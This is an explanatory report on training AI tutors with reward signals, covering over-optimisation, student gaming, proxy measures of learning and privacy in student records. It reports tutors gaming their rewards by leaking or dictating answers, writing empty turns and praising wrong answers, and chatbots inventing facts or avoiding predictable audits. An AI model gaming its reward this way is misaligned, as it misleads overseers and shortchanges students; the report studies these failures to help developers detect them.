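Tutors trained with a low penalty often stated the solution outright or left the student only a fragment such as "2+3=?", although their prompt told them not to reveal the answer. A higher penalty can lead to subtler evasions. In one problem, someone means to square a number but presses the square-root key and gets 9, and the student must work out what the right key would have shown. The number was 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor trained with a higher penalty (λ = 0.75) says the answer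 would have been 81, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and asks the student for it. The student replies 81, and the tutor praises them warmly. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* presents this conversation as an example of good guidance, though the tutor gives away its answer and that answer is wrong.

How often a tutor leaks also depends on what counts as a leak. *The Assistance Dilemma*, from the same research group, used a stricter definition for its training penalty, which counts naming the key method before the student has tried anything, even as a question. In that later work, a different judge found that the 2025 tutor gave away the solution in 83 percent of conversations, compared with 93 percent for the model it started from. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table, but they suggest that the earlier training mainly reduced the kinds of leak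 its own judges detected.

### A test the tutor never sees

*The Assistance Dilemma* uses a stronger defence, testing the student on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden. Being told the answer to the original problem doesn't help on this test, but the test alone did little to stop tutors from giving answers away.

During training, the tutor had no incentive to stop handing over solutions, because doing so did not lower the student's gain. The team trained four versions of the tutor, one with the full reward and three with one part removed. The student's normalised gain, the share of possible improvement that it achieved, was between 0.23 and 0.25 for all four, although some versions gave away far more solutions than others.

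Even the 2025 tutor, with its 83 percent leak rate, produced a gain of 0.13 on this test. Much of the improvement apparently comes from the student's own attempts, which gives a tutor another way to earn reward without teaching. During development, some tutors wrote turns with no content and were rewarded for the gain that the student made unaided.

Other tutors told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it. The test hid the tutor's sentence but not the student's, so the answer remained visible. The team added a rule against dictating to the student and read conversations to look for other tricks.

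In the final version, any conversation that breaks the rules on accuracy or giving away solutions earns −0.2, however much the student improves. This works better than subtracting a penalty from a reward that leaking has raised, and the same setting worked for every model size. Even the largest tutor still gave away 9 percent of solutions, the same as before training, so for that model the rules at most kept training from increasing leaks.

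### Why more training can make a tutor worse

All these tricks become more common as training optimises the reward more strongly. Over-optimisation begins when further training raises the measured reward but no longer improves the real outcome, or makes it worse.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with three possible outputs, one of them rare. Suppose they are a tutor's replies to a stuck student. A well-chosen hint has a teaching value of 0.9 and a reward of 0.62. A vague hint has a value of 0.6 and a reward of 0.48. A trivial question with lavish praise has a value of only 0.4 but a reward of 0.64, because the reward model overrates praise. The starting model gives each kind of hint 49 percent of the time and the trivial question 2 percent of the time. The table shows the best policy under this reward at different values of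 β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| β | Well-chosen hint | Vague hint | Trivial question | Average reward | Average teaching value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Training improves the teaching at first, because the largest difference in reward is between good and vague hints. The trivial question earns only 0.02 more reward than the good hint, and this difference matters only once the penalty is weak. A developer who checked the reward model on the original tutor's replies would have found it reliable, because 98 percent of those replies were hints, which the model ranked correctly.

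Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall at OpenAI. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller ones. The true score, from the large model, first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

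where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. It is back to zero where log d = a/b, which is about 2.7 times as far from the start. Larger reward models and more data gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance, which is a high threshold for a company that has to pay teachers for each one.

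An inaccurate reward doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that overrates every reply by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The harm comes from errors that favour some replies over others.

More recently, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained small chatbots with the usual penalty in place. Quality, as measured by two larger reward models, levelled off but did not collapse, and between 41 and 66 percent of the final increase in reward had no matching increase in quality.

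The chatbots failed in different ways depending on which reward model was used to train them. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and chatbots trained with it invented facts about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97 to 100 percent of tests. Another gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and chatbots trained with it left 67 to 98 percent of simple factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. A developer who checks a tutor only for invented facts could therefore miss that it often leaves simple questions unanswered.

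### Staying close, and checking at random

The standard protection against over-optimisation is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the true score at any given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. In an exploratory run with a looser penalty, Wang and colleagues saw quality fall 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under the two tightest penalties.

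A small KL divergence from the starting model doesn't guarantee that training is safe. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its reward rose while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. The KL divergence at that point was only about 0.007, though if this is an average per word, the change over a whole answer would be larger. By the end of training, the model wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test was 43 points lower than before.

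KL divergence also doesn't measure how much a change matters to a student. For example, adding "so it's 81, isn't it?" to a good hint changes few words but gives away the answer.

Developers can also update the reward model with new judgments as the tutor changes. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that this brought the reward back into line with an expert model's scores. But when the reward model learned only from numerical scores, training over-optimised it again within 200 steps of each update. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments was harder to over-optimise. This is a reason for tutor developers to collect teachers' explanations along with their scores.

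Wang and colleagues also tested random audits. For each audited reply, the training program replaced the proxy reward with the more trustworthy measure of quality and subtracted a penalty if the proxy reward had been much too high. They kept the expected penalty constant, so rarer audits carried larger penalties. Auditing 20 percent of replies instead of 2 percent raised the chatbot's win rate in comparisons by about four percentage points, while rare audits with severe penalties barely helped.

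Auditing only suspicious replies worked no better per audit than choosing replies at random. It also led to slightly more replies than expected just below the threshold for suspicion, an early sign that models can learn to avoid a predictable check. For an AI tutor, the equivalent of random auditing would be to give a random fifth of simulated students a proper unaided test. Once those results affect training, they become part of the reward, so the developer also needs a separate test whose results are never used in training.

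### Students who game the tutor

Students exploited tutoring software long before it ran on language models. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Ryan Baker and colleagues, 2004) used the term "gaming the system" for getting correct answers and moving ahead by exploiting regular patterns in the software's feedback and help, without thinking the problem through. Typical methods are guessing rapidly until the software accepts an answer and clicking through the hints until the last one reveals the solution.

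Baker's team observed school classes using a maths tutoring program. Students who frequently gamed the program scored substantially lower on a later test than students who never did, even after the researchers accounted for prior knowledge. Gaming was much more strongly linked to poorer learning than any other off-task behaviour they observed, such as chatting with classmates. The study was observational, so the link may exist partly because students who are already falling behind are more likely to game.

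Students can game a chatbot by persuading it to give away answers. Udeshi and colleagues report that some students try this with Khanmigo. When Khan Academy makes a change that reduces giveaways, students quickly find new ways to get them. The giveaway rate therefore rises and falls, and each change loses some, but not all, of its benefit after release.

Khan Academy's large reductions in answer giveaways may not last. Its live tests are short, and most mix old and new versions, so students have little chance to find a new version's weak points before the test ends.

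Khan Academy also checks new versions offline on 63 stored conversations in which Khanmigo gave away the answer. An LLM judge found these conversations and a human expert confirmed them. This is a sensible check that old tricks no longer work, but it can't include tricks students haven't invented yet.

If a company trained a tutor's weights on logs like Khan Academy's, gaming would distort the reward too. Suppose a student writes "I've tried everything" and the tutor either asks to see their work or shows the solution. The reward is 1 if the student's second try is right.

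| Second try right | Tutor asks to see the work | Tutor shows the solution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who really are stuck | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Students who are gaming | 10% | 95% | 85 points |

Showing the solution leads by 30 points if everyone who writes the message is really stuck, and by 46.5 points if 30 percent are gaming. If a tutor initially shows the solution 10 percent of the time and training reaches the optimum with β at 0.2, it will show the solution 33 percent of the time when nobody games and 53 percent when 30 percent do. Honest students will also get the solution more often, because they write the same message. As more students learn that the message works, showing the solution will lead by even more in the next set of logs.

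The log records each coaxed answer as correct, so a knowledge-tracing model trained on the log will overestimate what these students know and how much the tutor's replies helped. Students can also give deliberately false feedback, for instance by marking down every reply that withholds an answer, and developers can't reliably tell these ratings from honest ones in a log.

Removing conversations that look like gaming before training could also remove those of confused students, who ask for solutions too. In the Arizona State cybersecurity course, confused students did so more often than others. Removing all such conversations would leave the tutor with few examples of the students who most need help, and no practice in responding to a student who demands the answer.

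It may be better to keep those conversations and give no credit for a correct answer that follows a giveaway. This depends on detecting giveaways, and Khan Academy's judge misses 29 percent of them. A new trick is especially likely to go undetected because experts haven't yet labelled any examples of it.

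## Gains on the signal compared with tested learning

A reward can mislead even when neither the tutor nor the student exploits it, because a student who does better during a lesson may remember less of it a month later. To detect this, researchers have to test students later and without the tutor, and few have done so. Adak and colleagues found that 34 of their 88 studies measured any later result, and that there was even less evidence on transfer and delayed retention.

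### Practice that looks worse and teaches more

The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulty" for a condition that slows students down during practice but improves what they can do later. Examples are spacing practice out and mixing different kinds of problems.

In *The shuffling of mathematics problems improves learning*, Rohrer and Taylor (2007) taught college students to find the volume of four unusual solids, such as a wedge and a half cone. One group practised one solid at a time, while the other practised the same problems in mixed order. Both groups practised twice, a week apart, and took a test a week after the second session.

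| | One solid at a time | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Correct during practice | 89% | 60% |
| Correct on the test a week later | 20% | 63% |

Students who practised one solid at a time knew which formula to use before they read the problem. Those who practised mixed problems had to choose the formula each time, as they did on the test. The experiment had only 18 participants, and a mixed test suits students who practised that way, though most exams also mix their problems.

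An algorithm that chose the order of problems and was rewarded for correct answers in practice would learn to keep the solids separate. Next-item correctness at Khan Academy has a similar bias, because in a single-skill exercise a tutor gets no credit for teaching students to recognise which method a problem needs.

A developer can't fix this by rewarding mistakes, because difficulties are desirable only if students can overcome them and learn from doing so. A confusing explanation also lowers practice scores, but with no later benefit.

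### Two GPT-4 tutors in a Turkish high school

The best-known evidence that an AI tutor can raise practice scores and lower test scores comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). Nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 took part in autumn 2023. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for four 90-minute maths sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the semester's curriculum.

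In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, and students then worked through practice problems:

- The control group had textbooks and notes.
- The GPT Base group had a chat window like ChatGPT's, with a short prompt telling GPT-4 to tutor the student through the problem.
- The GPT Tutor group had the same window with a longer prompt. It contained the correct solution and common mistakes, both written by teachers, and told GPT-4 to give hints without revealing the full solution.

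Finally, all students took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and the practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Compared with the control group, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent, or about 0.2 SD. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent, but its users' exam scores did not differ significantly from the control group's. Given the margin of error, GPT Tutor's exam gain could be at most about 0.08 SD, compared with a practice gain of about 1.26 SD.

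A developer who used the practice score to choose between the two AI tutors would have picked the better one, since GPT Tutor's students also beat GPT Base's students on the exam. But the same score would have misled the developer about whether GPT Base was better than no tutor.

The study's first version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines why GPT Base did harm. When the researchers asked it each practice problem ten times, it answered correctly only 51 percent of the time. Its errors lowered students' practice scores, but the researchers found no evidence that its faulty reasoning carried over to the matching exam problems. Simple arithmetic slips, which students should have been able to catch, hurt practice scores about as much as faulty reasoning did. Both results suggest that students were copying without reading closely, and their most common opening message was "What is the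 answer?"

Students did not notice the effect on their learning. Those who had used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam than the control group. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam, but they had not. The same gap between perceived and actual results makes students' ratings a poor reward. Both groups also said they would give up more exam time for help from the AI than the control group would, by about two minutes for GPT Base and four for GPT Tutor.

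The experiment tested a 2023 model, so the sizes of the effects may not apply to current ones. A newer model would give far fewer wrong answers, so students who copied from it would score higher on the practice problems. But accuracy alone might not prevent the loss on the exam, because GPT-4's errors don't seem to have been the main cause of that loss. The experiment also can't show which part of the longer prompt helped, since GPT Tutor both withheld the solution and was given a correct one.

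### Three recent trials

More recent trials have tested newer models, and none found that AI tutoring lowered average test scores. The LearnLM trial in UK schools compared the model, supervised by qualified teachers, with human tutors and pre-written hints. StudentBench compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools who used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their remedial maths sessions.

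| Trial | Students | Compared with | Effect on unaided results | Delay before the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM, supervised | 165, aged 13–15 | human tutors | +5.5 points | until the next topic |
| LearnLM, supervised | the same | written hints | +10.0 points | until the next topic |
| StudentBench, AI tutors | 2,383 adults | no tutoring | +6.2 points | none |
| Khan Academy with Khanmigo | 6,902 results, one per student per term | usual remedial lessons | +0.04 SD a term | end of term |

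Only the Tennessee trial tested students well after most of the tutoring.

**LearnLM.** The UK trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* measured a fast signal, whether students got the same question right on a second try, and a slower one, whether they got the first question of the next topic right.

| | Second try | First question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
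| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 66.2% |

On the second try, tutored students do much better than students given a hint, but most of that advantage is gone by the next topic. For human tutors, it shrinks from 25.8 points to 4.5. Second-try results also barely differ between LearnLM and human tutors, because more than nine in ten students succeed with either. If LearnLM is better for transfer, which the trial found 93.6 percent likely, a reward based on the second try would barely reflect it. The researchers call the next topic their best available test of durable learning, but they had no external exam. They also randomly assigned the tutor for each session, so the same student could have LearnLM one day and a human the next, and a later exam could not have separated their effects.

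In StudentBench, Northcutt and colleagues gave participants a GRE practice test, an hour of tutoring, and then a second test with new questions and no help. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than no tutoring did, and human tutoring by 7.04. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of tutoring were equivalent, meaning that any difference was probably smaller than about 4 points. They found this equivalence for the maths section and for both sections combined, but not for the verbal section alone.

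The group without tutoring watched videos unrelated to the GRE, and no group practised without a tutor. The 6 points therefore include whatever gain an hour of practice alone would have produced. The study also can't show how much participants remembered a week later. The researchers say they tested participants immediately because AI models change so fast that a long study may be out of date before it is published.

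StudentBench also tests expert judgment as a proxy for learning. Expert tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and their rankings clearly separated most of the AI tutors. Students' learning gains did not differ detectably between the 12 AI tutors that taught both sections (p = 0.755), ranging only from 12.1 to 16.0 points. The rankings may still be related to learning, because with about 160 sessions per tutor, the study could reliably detect a difference between two tutors only if it was at least about 5 points, which is more than the gap between the best and the worst.

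**Khanmigo in Tennessee.** Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose which grades in each school would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo over two school years. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included other practice software without an AI tutor. The study measured results with MAP, a maths test the district already gave every student three times a year. Scores rose by 0.062 SD per school year across both years, just short of the usual standard for significance. The gain was 0.020 SD in the first year, which could easily be chance, and 0.084 SD in the second.

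Khanmigo may not have contributed to this gain. Eames and colleagues (2026) estimated that an hour of Khan Academy practice without the AI tutor raises MAP scores by 0.0047 SD. Students in the Tennessee trial practised for 10.8 hours in the second year, which at that rate would raise scores by about 0.05 SD. The measured gain was 0.033 SD higher, which is less than its standard error of 0.041. So the gains don't clearly exceed those expected from the practice platform alone, though the data are also consistent with a modest benefit from the tutor. The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so it could not measure the tutor's contribution directly.

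Students gave Khanmigo, the tutor, little chance to help. Only 14.5 percent of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Another 39.4 percent were bare answers to the tutor's questions, and 24.2 percent were clicks on suggested prompts.

In a companion experiment in the same district, the researchers randomised whether students had access to an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. AI help improved students' accuracy on the next question. On a short test a week later, the effect was positive but small and imprecisely estimated. Developers need a comparison like this before using next-question accuracy as a reward, but it remains unclear how much of the gain lasts a week.

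### What a stand-in for later learning requires

Medicine has long faced this problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that researchers use in place of outcomes that take longer to observe, such as blood pressure in place of strokes.

GPT Base raised practice scores, which normally go with good exam results, but lowered exam scores. Two heart drugs also improved a measure while worsening the outcome it normally predicts. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed encainide and flecainide to suppress the extra beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers took patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed and gave half of them a placebo instead. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.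 The drugs did reduce the extra beats, but they also harmed the heart in ways that counting beats did not reveal.

A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is therefore not enough. Ross Prentice, a statistician, proposed a stricter condition in 1989:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

For an AI tutor, T is the student's later test result, S is the signal during tutoring, and Z is which tutor the student had. The condition is that once you know whether a student got the next item right, knowing which tutor she had doesn't change your prediction of her test result. The signal has to capture the tutor's whole effect on the test result.

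Training can break a link that used to hold between the reward signal and learning, as in this invented example. With the old tutor, 60 of 100 students get the next item right. The developer trains a new tutor on next-item correctness, and it learns to show a worked pattern that students can copy. Another 20 students now get the next item right, but they learn no more than before.

| | Old tutor | New tutor |
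|---|---|---|
| Students who get the next item right | 60 | 80 |
| Of these, pass a test a month later | 42 (70%) | 48 (60%) |
| Students who get the next item wrong | 40 | 20 |
| Of these, pass a test a month later | 12 (30%) | 6 (30%) |
| All who pass | 54 | 54 |

The developer would have predicted 62 passes from the old tutor's figures (70 percent of 80 plus 30 percent of 20), but only 54 students pass, the same number as with the old tutor. Checking the correlation again would not reveal the problem, because students of the new tutor who get the next item right are still twice as likely to pass as those who don't. The correlation mostly reflects which students were stronger to begin with.

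Better evidence comes from a series of randomised experiments that each measure both the signal and later test scores. If larger gains in next-item correctness go with larger gains in test scores across these experiments, the signal is useful for choosing between similar changes. Most of Khan Academy's experiments can't show this because each student sees both versions, so researchers can't attribute a student's test score to either one. To test this, Khan Academy would have to assign each student to one version for weeks or months.

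Even if experiments confirm that gains on the signal go with gains in tested learning, the result applies only to tutors similar to those in the experiments. Training reinforces whatever raises the signal, including behaviour that no earlier experiment covered, which is how over-optimisation begins.

The link researchers found between finished exercises and test scores can also break down on a platform where students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI this way.

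### From engagement to test scores at Khan Academy

Khan Academy supports its metrics by arguing that students who engage more deeply with Khanmigo do better on the next item, that students who get items right bring more skills to "proficient", and that students with more proficient skills score higher on tests. The evidence is stronger for the later steps in this argument, which are further from what the chatbot does.

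The evidence for the first link is a correlation between cognitive engagement and next-item correctness that Weatherholtz and colleagues found in 2025. Students who explain their reasoning to a chatbot may already understand more, so the correlation doesn't show that a tutor trained to draw out longer explanations would help other students answer the next item correctly.

The link between correct items and proficient skills exists partly by definition, because Khan Academy awards skill levels for correct answers. For the same reason, the link provides little evidence about whether the knowledge lasts.

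Eames and colleagues provide the best evidence for the last link, from mastered skills to test scores. They used differences in practice between classrooms to estimate how much an hour on the platform raises MAP scores. The estimated gain was 0.0086 SD per hour in classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills efficiently, compared with 0.0047 SD on average. This supports the view that mastering skills matters more than time spent. But the estimates are for practice without Khanmigo, when students had to reach "proficient" without a chatbot's help. If a tutor learned to get students through exercises faster, each proficient skill might raise test scores less.

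The Tennessee trial is a partial check, since its students did have Khanmigo. Each extra skill they brought to "proficient" per week was associated with a MAP score 0.015 SD higher at the end of the term. The link therefore seems to hold when a chatbot is available, although these students rarely used it, and students who master more skills probably differ in other ways. A more direct problem is that Khan Academy also uses MAP scores to choose each student's exercises, so the practice closely matches the test. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add Tennessee's state test, which has no such connection to the platform.

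More chats with Khanmigo were associated with slightly higher scores, by 0.006 SD for each weekly chat, but the association disappeared once the researchers accounted for skills mastered. Chats may still be useful. If they help students master skills, accounting for skills removes that benefit from the estimate. The trial can't show whether chats help, because the programme raised practice, skills and chats together. Dividing the programme's total effect by the number of chats would attribute 0.040 SD to each weekly chat, which the researchers consider implausible for a single conversation.

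A chain can also be true at every link and add up to very little. In StudentBench's maths sessions, Northcutt and colleagues found three statistically significant associations:

- When an AI tutor took 10 seconds longer to reply, students sent 5.19 fewer messages.
- Students who sent 10 more messages got 0.52 more practice problems right.
- Students who got 10 more practice problems right gained 5.62 points more on the test.

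Multiplied together, the three associations imply that students whose tutor replies 10 seconds faster solve about 0.27 more practice problems and score 0.15 points higher on the test, where one GRE question is worth 3.7 points. Even if all three were causal, rewarding fast replies or more messages would add almost nothing to test scores through extra practice.

The effect may weaken along Khan Academy's chain in the same way, and the chain also starts with few students. According to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, only around 15 percent of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it. If better replies raised those students' test scores by 0.1 SD, the average for all students with access would rise by 0.015 SD.

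### Delayed tests as a check on training

A delayed test is most reliable as a check before release. A developer randomly assigns students to the old or the new tutor, keeps each student on one version, and tests everyone without help some weeks later. The number of students needed depends mostly on how small a gain the developer wants to detect. The table uses the same formula as for CK-12's aids, with the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the gain. The last column assumes a pretest that correlates 0.8 with the later test, so adjusting for it removes 64 percent of the variance.

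| Gain to detect | Students per version | With a test beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 140 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 570 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 2,260 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,250 | 14,130 |

A developer needs only a few hundred students to detect harm as large as GPT Base's, but thousands to confirm a small improvement. Even more are needed if schools assign whole classes instead of individual students, because classmates' results tend to be similar. With 25 students per class and a correlation of 0.05 between classmates, the developer needs 2.2 times as many students. If a third of the students miss the later test, the developer needs 50% more on top of that.

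The Tennessee trial, which took place in real schools, was precise enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.05 SD a term. A trial of the same design would need about seven times as many schools, or nearly 130, to detect an effect of 0.02 SD, which would be a respectable result for one change to a chatbot.

Researchers can avoid most of the cost of testing by using tests that schools already give, as the Tennessee researchers did with MAP. Recruiting participants is more expensive. Northcutt and colleagues offered $50 a session, so the 2,469 sessions they analysed cost about $123,000 in payments alone. Detecting a 2-point difference between two of their AI tutors would take roughly 1,050 students per tutor, or $105,000 for both, and bringing people back a month later would add to that.

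A platform could also add a review question to practice two or three weeks after a chat, on the same skill and with the chatbot switched off. Each question takes a student about a minute. If 60 percent get it right, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9,400 answers per version. These answers are hard to collect because many students don't come back to the skill. Khan Academy's test of the attempt summary had a margin of error of nearly 4 percent, on a question that students answered minutes later. Halving that margin would take four times as many conversations, or about 2.4 million. A review question also measures retention more than transfer, so it complements an outside exam but can't replace one.

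### Delayed tests as part of the reward

Using delayed test results directly as the reward is feasible only if the tutor has few options to choose from, so it is not feasible for training a chatbot's every word. With a six-week delay, a developer gets eight or nine rounds of feedback a year. Detecting a 0.05 SD difference between any two of 20 tutor versions would take about 45,000 students, even with a test beforehand.

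A more practical approach is to keep training on the fast signals and use delayed tests to decide how much each should count. CK-12's designers chose the weights in their combined reward by judgment. Because CK-12 showed its aids at random, it could add a review question some weeks later and look for the weights that best predict which aids helped students remember. If an aid improved students' second tries but not their later answers, CK-12 would lower the weight on second tries. The developer would have to repeat this after each substantial round of training, since the new tutor might produce the same fast signals in a different way.

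Fast signals can produce lasting gains when the tutor has few ways to exploit them. The algorithm in the Taipei Python course used students' interactions to adjust the difficulty of practice problems. Adak and colleagues report that, after five months, students who used it scored higher on a final exam taken without AI help than students who had a fixed sequence of problems. The algorithm could not write hints or give away answers, so this result doesn't show that training a chatbot's replies on similar signals would work as well.

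Once delayed results influence training, the tutor can learn to raise them too, for instance by drilling the kinds of questions that appear in the reviews. A developer can make this harder by changing the questions and testing skills in unfamiliar forms. Ideally, someone other than the developer writes the exam that the developer keeps out of training.

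## What training on student records can expose

To use a delayed test in training, a developer has to know weeks later which conversations belong to which student. The platform therefore has to keep the conversations, which contain more than schoolwork, and a way to link them to students.

### What students tell a tutor

Even the short algebra log shows a girl's mistake, how long she took to correct it and what her teacher thinks of her reasoning. A year of such entries would show how able she is, how easily she gives up and how late at night she works. She could also write a chat message like this invented one: "sorry i missed thursday, mums back in hospital and fractions are worse when im tired bc of my dyslexia". The message doesn't include her name, but it mentions a family illness, a disability and how she feels.

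Students often confide in human tutors. Perczel and colleagues sorted five-minute segments of 195 tutoring projects by activity. Building rapport and giving personal guidance took up to a quarter of the first session and up to a tenth of the last. About a fifth of the time spent on rapport and guidance went to encouragement and emotional support. These students worked with one mentor for months, so they may have confided more than they would in a homework chatbot.

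Students also reveal who they are by accident. *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) collects university students' conversations with ChatGPT in a course on artificial intelligence. Its compilers removed 6,413 possible identifiers. The main source was pasted error messages, which can include the name of the student's folder or GitHub account.

### Why dialogue is hard to anonymise

A developer can remove the names from a table of marks by deleting one column, although a rare combination of marks may still identify a student. Names are harder to remove from a dialogue because they can appear anywhere and in any spelling.

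In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 sessions that a US platform had already cleaned with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal details. They found 201 messages with details that Presidio had missed, including 159 names. It can miss a name typed in lower case, as in "hey olivia", even when it recognises "hey Olivia". Presidio also removed text by mistake in about 65 percent of the messages it had redacted. In one, it apparently took the decimals of 9351 ÷ 7 for a driving licence number. Losing numbers makes the dialogues much less useful for training a maths tutor.

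Names are ambiguous too. "Riemann" may refer to a student or a kind of sum, and "Jordan" may be a character in a word problem. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a two-step method for removing identifying details in *Redact or Keep?*. Two small models mark everything that might identify someone, then a larger model uses the context to classify each marked item as one to remove or keep. They tested the method on 100 short and 100 long maths sessions.

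| System | Identifiers found, short sessions | Identifiers found, long sessions | Redactions that were right (short / long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, standard settings | 82.4% | 90.6% | 15% / 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the whole dialogue | 77.0% | 38.9% | 96% / 98% |
| Two-stage system | 97.8% | 97.7% | 93% / 95% |

On a harder set, where students' names appeared alongside names from word problems, the two-stage system found 89.2 and 94.5 percent.

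The National Tutoring Observatory, a research project that collects tutoring sessions for other researchers, uses a similar pair of small models. *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)* (Kizilcec, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's first release, 4,654 maths transcripts from a charity that tutors low-income students. The models found 97.7 percent of identifiers in 100 test transcripts. Those transcripts averaged about 5,100 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 389 in the released ones, so the models may have missed a different share of identifiers in the release.

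Each long session in Zhang and colleagues' test had about 14 turns with an identifier. At a miss rate of 2.3 percent, 28 percent of such sessions would keep at least one identifier if misses were independent. In practice, misses cluster. For example, one of the weaker systems missed 10 of the 56 uses of the name Isaac in a single dialogue.

The Observatory replaces identifiers with invented ones instead of blanks, so that any real name it misses looks invented too. This works well when a real name is missed once, but less well in a case like Isaac's, where a reader would see 46 uses of one name and 10 of another for the same boy.

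Miss rates don't count disclosures like the message about the hospital. The Observatory's list has 15 types of identifier, such as names, schools, dates and phone numbers, but it doesn't include illness, disability or family trouble. De-identification leaves those details in, so it protects students only if nobody can tell whose they are, and a classmate might be able to even though a stranger probably couldn't.

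### How TeachLM handled 100,000 hours of sessions

Polygence, the tutoring company behind TeachLM, relied on its terms of use and privacy policy, excluded people who had opted out, and told participants at the start of each call that it was recording. Perczel and colleagues removed personal details on the company's own servers before training. Polygence's contracts bar outside providers from training their own models on the data.

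The paper mainly describes removing personal details about tutors, some of whom have public profiles. These details include their background, education, opinions and life experiences. The paper mentions that people spot-checked the results but doesn't report what share of details was missed, so the results can't be compared with the Observatory's. The team also used an outside company's service to transcribe the recordings, so that service handled them before the transcripts were cleaned.

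Project details in these sessions may be a bigger privacy risk than names. Polygence students work on projects such as sewing a historically accurate nineteenth-century dress or building a helmet that detects concussion, and over 80 percent of completed projects end in something the student can show, such as a paper or a podcast. Anyone who has seen the dress could recognise its maker from the transcript. The company's simulated students add to this risk because they imitate particular real students.

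### Four routes into a model

How much a finished tutor can reveal depends heavily on how the records enter training. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways that data can enter training, using 6,554 artificial pieces of computer code. Almost half contained a line that opens a file, and in half of those the team inserted an invented personal file path, such as one containing the name Megan Collins. They counted a piece as memorised if a model given the beginning produced a near copy of the rest, and a comparison model that had never trained on the piece did not.

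| How the text enters training | Ordinary code memorised | Personal file paths memorised |
|---|---|---|
| As text to imitate | 17.6% | 50% |
| As preferred and rejected replies, with no reward model | 18.2–19.5% | 0.6% |
| As labelled examples for a reward model | 0.9% | 0% |
| As prompts in reinforcement learning | under 0.5% | not reported |

The second row uses different models from the other rows. It also uses a close relative of direct preference optimisation, the method Scarlatos and colleagues used for their tutor. For the last row, the team tested whether the model could complete the prompt itself.

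A tutor trained by imitation is more likely to repeat student records than one trained with a reward model, because imitation raises the probability of the student's or tutor's exact words. A reward model is trained on the same words, but it gives the tutor only a score for each new reply, which can carry little information about a name or a story. A developer still has to protect the reward model as carefully as the logs, because it was trained on their text.

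For an AI tutor, this means thumbs-up ratings are fairly safe if they go through a reward model. Teachers' edits are riskier when a developer uses them as preference pairs, because the tutor then trains directly on both the original message and the edited one.

An averaged number, such as CK-12's score for a hint, can reveal something about a student to a person who sees it change, even though it contains no text. If 70 of 100 students have answered correctly, the next student's answer raises the average to 70.3 percent if it is right and lowers it to 69.3 percent if it is wrong. CK-12's students see only the winning hint, which reveals far less.

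### What later training does to old memories

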